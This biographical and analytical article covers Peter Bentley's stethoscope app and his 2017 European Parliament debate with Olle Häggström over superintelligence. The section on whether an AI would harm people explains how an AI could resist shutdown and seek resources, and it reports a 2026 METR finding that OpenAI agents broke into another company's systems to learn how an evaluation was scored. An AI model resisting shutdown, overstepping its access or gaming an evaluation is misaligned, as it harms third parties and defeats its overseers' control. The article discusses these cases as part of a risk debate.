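In his December 2009 article in *The Independent*, Laurance called the app a major advance in medical technology. He wrote that, according to cardiologists, it had saved lives, but he described no such case. The one cardiologist he quoted, Glenn Nordehn, called it the best thing in medical equipment "for a very long time". Nordehn later worked with Bentley on collecting heart sounds. When the *Evening Standard* suggested in 2010 that the app had saved lives, Londonist's *UCL Researcher Designs iPhone Stethoscope* (2010) pointed out that the newspaper had no evidence for this.

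*The Guardian* then reported that more than three million doctors had downloaded the app, and the BBC repeated the figure in *Phone app turns mobile into stethoscope to monitor heartbeat*. According to Dolan's *An iPhone app isn't "disappearing" stethoscopes*, the newspaper corrected this to three million people, not necessarily doctors, by Bentley's own count. The medical-app site iMedicalApps called the software "a glorified microphone", unsuitable for detecting life-threatening conditions, and noted that body fat distorts the sound.

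Bentley blamed regulation for holding back further products, such as a phone-based ultrasound scanner. Britain's medical-device regulator said it was assessing apps case by case.

### What the heart-sound studies could show

Nordehn, but not Bentley, worked on *Artificial Neural Network Analysis of Heart Sounds Captured From an Acoustic Stethoscope* (Palm, Burns and colleagues, 2010). The researchers built an adapter that connected an ordinary stethoscope to the phone, recorded heart sounds and emailed them with iStethoscope Pro. A neural network then classified the sounds as normal or as one of four murmurs, each caused by a narrowed or leaking valve.

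It was right 45% of the time. Guessing among five equally common classes would be right 20% of the time. Palm and colleagues put doctors' accuracy at classifying heart sounds at 20–40%, but they based that range on other evidence rather than on doctors listening to the same recordings.

They also reported sensitivities (the share of each condition that the network caught) of 50–75%. Those figures don't quite fit the 45% overall accuracy, which is a weighted average of the sensitivities for all five classes and so would be at least 50% if every class reached 50%. Either at least one class did worse, possibly the normal hearts, or the researchers calculated sensitivity in some other way. Poor results on normal hearts would be a serious flaw, because the researchers hoped to reduce the growing number of patients with harmless murmurs who are sent for scans.

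The experiment showed that a phone could record and send heart sounds well enough for a distant computer to sort them better than chance. It did not test the app as most people used it, because a real stethoscope, not the phone's microphone, picked up the sound. It also could not show that the app diagnosed heart disease. That would require recordings made with the phone's microphone from patients whose valves doctors had also checked by ultrasound, and a count of false alarms among healthy people.

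A later contest came closer to ordinary use because it included recordings that members of the public had sent in through the app. Gomes, Bentley and colleagues reported weak results in *Classifying Heart Sounds*. When the winning team's neural network labelled a recording normal, it was right only 35% of the time. Its most accurate label was for recordings spoiled by other noise, which was correct 92% of the time. The corresponding figures for Bentley's UCL team were 46% and 58%. Both teams did better on less noisy recordings from a hospital.

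Later research supports the basic idea of using a phone's microphone as a stethoscope. King's College London's *Smartphones show promise as electronic stethoscopes* (2022) describes a study of more than 5,000 recordings from a different app, Echoes, which found the quality good enough for use by the general population. Diagnosis also requires interpreting the recordings correctly.

### Kazoova, Braintree and thesqua.re

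Bentley's company roles are also known mainly from biographies, which list them without saying what came of them. He co-founded Kazoova, an online marketplace for unusual activities. From 2016 to 2019 he was chief technology officer of Braintree Ltd, an AI company (not the PayPal-owned payments firm of the same name). He held that post when he spoke in Brussels, so he had a commercial as well as an academic interest in AI.

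He has also advised thesqua.re, an online marketplace for serviced apartments, where he helped create a sustainability measure called EcoGrade. By 2020 he was an AI consultant to technology start-ups, according to the author biography in Che & Chandler's *10 Short Lessons in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*.

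## The European Parliament debate on whether to fear AI

In 2002 Bentley had called truly intelligent computers "nearly a reality", but by July 2016 he was harder to impress. Google's program AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In an interview for Inside Science's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Bentley called playing games "a hugely simple task" because the rules are exact and there is a clear winner. He said real intelligence is for surviving in a messy world that is trying to kill you. He was more generous about computers' creativity, saying they already had ideas he wished he had thought of.

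He took this view to Brussels fifteen months later. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish member of the European Parliament's liberal group, had asked STOA to organise a debate with experts. Earlier that year the Parliament had adopted recommendations on civil law for robots, including the idea of giving some robots legal personality, which was new to many members. Giménez Barbat wanted future laws to draw on expert advice and warned against legislating for problems that do not exist.

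In *Will artificial intelligence really improve our lives?*, Boucher (2017) announced the workshop for 19 October 2017. The workshop opened with a lecture by Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist known for arguing that violence has declined. He presented long-run measures of human wellbeing as grounds for general optimism, and four panellists then discussed whether that optimism should extend to AI.

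Boucher and Lawrie (2017), in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*, summarised the positions in the debate. Only Bentley ruled out the danger. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford, wanted people to shape AI's development to get the benefits and limit the problems. Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, thought the chance of severe harm might be small but the stakes were high enough to take it seriously. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, from Mainz, called for rational risk management and a global code of ethics.

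Bentley said of superhuman AI, "It's entirely irrational to even conceive that it will emerge", as quoted in Häggström's *A spectacularly uneven AI report* (2018). He argued mainly from experience. According to Häggström's *The AI meeting in Brussels last week* (2017), Bentley told the audience that every advance takes hard work, each new algorithm solves one specific problem, and early success always gives way to diminishing returns. This is an opponent's summary, but Bentley made much the same argument in print.

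Häggström replied that the human brain already runs software that can solve an open-ended range of problems. He also repeated an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that developers would find their work slow and their programs stupid even a year or two before a breakthrough. Their frustration therefore doesn't show whether a breakthrough is near or far away.

The four panellists turned their talks into position papers, which the European Parliament published on 26 March 2018. STOA let them argue in their own way, and the papers do not represent the Parliament's opinion. Bentley's chapter, *The Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence: Dispelling Common Myths*, comes first. The collection also appeared in Spanish as *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018). In her foreword, Giménez Barbat sided with Bentley and dismissed as science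 fiction the idea that robots would want to rule the world.

### Whose judgement counts

Bentley complained that the debate rarely included the people who understand AI best, "the computer scientists and engineers who spend their days building the smart solutions". He was one of them, then working as chief technology officer of the AI company Braintree. He distinguished real AI, such as voice assistants and fraud detection, from fictional AI that kills everyone. He compared real AI programs to the gears and springs in a machine. A broken spring can stop the product from working, he wrote, but it cannot turn into a killer robot.

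Häggström doubted that building AI makes someone an authority on its future, since nobody expects farmers to be the best forecasters of agriculture. He also pointed out that the builders disagree among themselves. Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan, both prominent AI researchers, took catastrophic scenarios seriously.

Bentley cited a 2017 survey in which AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years. He dismissed this as another bad forecast, like that of Claude Shannon, a founder of computer science, who in 1961 expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 to 15 years. The survey may well be a poor guide to dates, but it is good evidence that many of the people Bentley claimed to speak for did not share his certainty.

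### First law: intelligence grows only under challenge

Bentley used his first law to answer the fear that an AI able to rewrite itself would soon become superintelligent. He argued from research on artificial life that intelligence develops only to overcome difficulties that are pressing, varied and unpredictable. Most organisms survive without a brain. Police software that reads number plates could modify itself forever without becoming more intelligent, because reading plates doesn't require more intelligence. To turn such a program into a general intelligence, people would have to set it ever harder and more varied challenges, develop new algorithms to meet them and keep the ones that worked.

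Users of genetic algorithms will recognise this. The tables evolved in Bentley's doctoral work were under no selection pressure to be better than the fitness function required. But the law is only about what progress needs, and people can supply it. AI companies have good reason to set their systems harder tasks, because customers pay for systems that can do them.

People also don't have to devise each challenge themselves. In the same week as the workshop, Google's AI company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. The programmers still chose the game and defined winning, as Bentley would have expected. The first law therefore gives good reason to doubt that an AI will become brilliant by accident, but it doesn't limit how fast one could improve under the right pressure.

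### Whether an AI would want to harm people

In his reply, Häggström objected to Bentley's claim, attached to the first law, that nothing suggests a superintelligence would "ever wish to harm us". He did not discuss the law itself. Bentley thought people were projecting their own violence onto machines. He expected AI to develop alongside people and suit their needs, as crops, livestock and pets have done, and noted that our cats and dogs are not planning to kill us.

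Häggström answered with a theory developed by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It distinguishes an AI's final goal from the instrumental goals that help to achieve it. An AI whose final goal is to keep a factory running will fail if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody told it to value its own survival. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power. A sufficiently capable planner would have the same reasons with almost any final goal, and these can conflict with what people want even if the AI has no malice. Häggström complained that Bentley had cited his book on the subject and heard him explain the theory in Brussels, yet gave no reason for rejecting it.

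In 2018 the theory rested mostly on reasoning about how an ideal planner would act, so Bentley could fairly have asked for observations. But a wish to harm was the wrong thing to look for, because programs can defeat their makers' intentions without wishing for anything. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which he co-wrote that year, describes many that did. The comparison with pets is also weak. People could breed dogs to suit themselves partly because they were cleverer than dogs, and nobody would have that advantage over a superintelligence.

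In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a security evaluation. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. The incident provides some direct evidence for Häggström's warning that AI systems could cause harm in pursuit of something else. However, the agents were not superintelligent, and the incident does not show that a superintelligence would threaten human survival.

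### Second law: each problem needs its own structure

The second law concerns the belief that enough simulated neurons would make an AI cleverer than a person. Bentley replied that organisation matters more than quantity. Seeing, moving muscles and storing memories each require a different arrangement of neurons, and some animals do remarkable things with very few. A more intelligent AI would need a new structure for every new kind of problem, and each addition would have to leave the existing structures working. Engineers have no mathematics to predict what a new structure can do, so they must use trial and error.

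For support, Bentley turned to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search methods in the 1990s. Roughly, for any two methods A and B that never check the same place twice:

average performance of A over all possible problems = average performance of B over all possible problems

A method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. Bentley concluded that no universal structure can exist and that each new problem needs a new algorithm.

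Häggström called the theorem trivial because it describes a world with no structure. For example, suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of 100 boxes in a row. A searcher will open 50.5 boxes on average to find it, whatever order they choose. But if each empty box contains a note giving the direction of the prize, a searcher who starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time will open at most seven. The real world is full of such hints. Häggström had made this argument a decade earlier against the creationist William Dembski, who used the theorem to suggest that evolution could not work.

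Bentley's own research supports Häggström here. One genetic algorithm produced tables, prisms and boat hulls because small changes to the genes usually made small changes to the shape, so a good design helped it find a better one. The theorem does rule out a method that is best at every conceivable problem, but a superintelligence would only have to beat people at the problems that arise in this world.

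Bentley had already discussed the human brain, so it is harder to use as a decisive counterargument. He agreed that one brain can handle speech, driving and investment, but said it does so by combining many specialised structures that nobody knows how to build. He added in a note that people are not yet clever enough to create intelligence and do not understand why some of their best AI methods work. These were reasonable grounds for expecting slow progress but poor grounds for "never", since brains evolved without anyone understanding how to build them.

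He also cited two older results about the limits of computing. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Henry Rice's theorem extends this to other questions about what programs do, so an AI that rewrites itself has no general way to be certain that a change works in every case. But proofs about particular programs are possible, and a self-modifying AI could make useful changes without certainty, as human programmers do.

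Bentley challenged readers to find one AI that could use the same method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game, run a robot along a crowded street, wash dishes and plan an investment strategy. No such system existed in 2018. By late 2026, general-purpose models trained with broadly the same methods could hold a spoken conversation, write software, prove theorems and draft an investment plan. Washing dishes and running a robot along a crowded street have remained much harder, so Bentley's list still reflects a real gap between office work and physical work. But this progress has undermined his explanation for that gap, which was that every task needs its own algorithm.

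He was also only partly right about size. Structure did matter, since most of today's language models use a network design that dates from 2017. But the models then gained one ability after another largely because developers made them bigger and trained them on more data, without inventing a new structure for each.

### Third law: intelligence needs exhaustive testing

The third idea Bentley disputed was that AI must become exponentially more intelligent because computers keep getting faster. Häggström called this a straw man, because no serious writer on the subject, not even the optimistic inventor Ray Kurzweil, thought that computing power alone would be enough.

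Bentley's answer to it was more interesting. He argued that a second exponential works in the opposite direction. Any small change to an intelligent system may damage abilities it already has, so developers must test everything again, and the number of cases to test can explode. He imagined an AI that sorts objects into two classes by their features:

number of possible objects = (values per feature)^(number of features)

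If an AI sorts objects into two classes, and the objects differ only in which of ten colours they are, there are ten kinds of object to test. If each colour has ten shades, there are 100. With 100 features of ten values each, there are 10^100, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 10^73 times the age of the universe. Bentley asked readers to imagine that the AI was driving their car and the two classes were "road" and "obstacle". He insisted that "partial testing is not sufficient". He also compared the growing difficulty of increasing intelligence to the difficulty of approaching the speed of light.

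Häggström replied that all engineering relies on partial testing, and invited Bentley to work out how many cases the makers of Microsoft Word would have had to check. A document of just 100 digits has 10^100 possible versions. Bentley's own examples also involve partial testing. Google had driven its autonomous cars about 2.8 million kilometres by June 2016, but that covers only a tiny share of what can happen on a road, and evolution did not test brains on every possible situation.

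Partial testing works because similar cases usually have similar results, and because a random sample can be used to estimate the error rate across a huge number of cases. If a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 cases chosen at random from those it will meet in use, its error rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about one in 1,000, almost regardless of how many cases are possible. But one error in 1,000 is far too many for a car's brakes, and the estimate no longer holds if conditions change or the system behaves differently during testing. Bentley was right that testing becomes very demanding once lives depend on the result.

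However, his larger conclusion does not follow. Inadequate testing makes a system untrustworthy, but people can still build and release it. A powerful AI that nobody had managed to test properly is close to what Häggström feared.

### Certifying each use

Bentley supported some regulation. He wanted each safety-critical use of AI to be tested and certified, with a clear statement of how well the system performs a defined task. A system that goes on learning would have to be retested, much as pilots are, because an earlier pass is little evidence of how the system performs after it has changed. People would also need training, since a driver who has to take over when the software reaches its limits must be alert and know what to do.

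He asked why there were no new road-safety tests for driverless cars, no new driving tests for their owners and no standard signal to tell pedestrians that a car has detected them. He also wanted rules to stop personalised news feeds from polarising the public. He thought alarm about superintelligence could lead to deaths by drawing attention away from these problems. He also feared that grand claims would lead to regulations that stifle innovation and to another AI winter.

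This is the strongest part of the chapter, and much of it is compatible with what his opponents wanted. Häggström also worried about nearer dangers, such as terrorists using autonomous weapons. The two sides disagreed over whether governments should also prepare for superintelligence. Certification by use works best when a product has one purpose, so it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose users keep finding new uses for it.

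Häggström pointed out a contradiction in Bentley's views on forecasting. Bentley wrote that "we are terrible at predicting the future" and that even world experts nearly always get it wrong, but he was certain that superintelligence would not arrive. Bentley's own 2002 forecast is an example of the optimism he was criticising. A record of premature forecasts is a reason to expect AI to take longer than its enthusiasts say, but it does not show whether superintelligence will eventually arrive.

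### Pinker's support

A few days after publication, Pinker recommended Bentley's chapter in particular on Twitter and said he made similar arguments in his own book *Enlightenment Now*. Boucher's *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* (2018) quotes Pinker as calling the whole volume a "superb collection, from real experts".

At the workshop, Pinker had asked why anyone would give a machine bad goals or program it to preserve itself at all costs. Häggström answered that choosing safe goals is extremely difficult, and that self-preservation can arise without anybody programming it. Pinker also worried that people already anxious about nuclear war and the climate might give up on the future if they heard of another threat. Häggström thought this was a bad reason to keep quiet about a danger that might be real, especially for a defender of open inquiry like Pinker. Häggström's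 argument was stronger on this point. Pinker's support gave Bentley's chapter a famous advocate but no separate evidence, since Pinker is a psychologist who relied on much the same reasoning.

### Bentley's later statements

Bentley seems to have written little about superintelligence since then. Clegg, reviewing the 2020 book for Pop Science Books, noted with approval that it played down worries about "impending AI doom". On a later, undated page of book recommendations, Bentley told readers who want to know what can go wrong with AI to read *Rage Inside the Machine*, a book about prejudice in algorithms by his friend Robert Elliott Smith, instead of reading about "singularities or other such nonsense".

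The publisher's description of the 2024 book on NetGalley, a site that offers new books to reviewers, has more about harm, including a warning that AI "in the wrong hands" can produce fake images and false information that damage societies. Bentley had never denied this danger, which comes from people misusing AI, and the wording is probably the publisher's.

His recent journalism is mostly about everyday technology. The titles on his Science Focus author page, *Dr Peter Bentley*, include pieces on deepfakes, AI in the film industry and robot vacuum cleaners, but none on AI as an existential risk. He comes closest to his Brussels argument in Science Focus' *The real reason big tech broke the promise of humanoid robots*, written after the arrival of ChatGPT. He says mass-produced humanoid robots are "well beyond the horizon" because their surroundings are so varied and the safety problems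 are "immense". As evidence, he says almost every car manufacturer has given up on full autonomy. However, driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in several American cities by 2025.

None of this suggests that he has changed his mind. He still distrusts hype, expects most grand promises to fail in the physical world and prefers to discuss harms that already exist. But he does not appear to have said publicly whether the general-purpose models of the past few years affect his second law, or whether he would still use the word "never".
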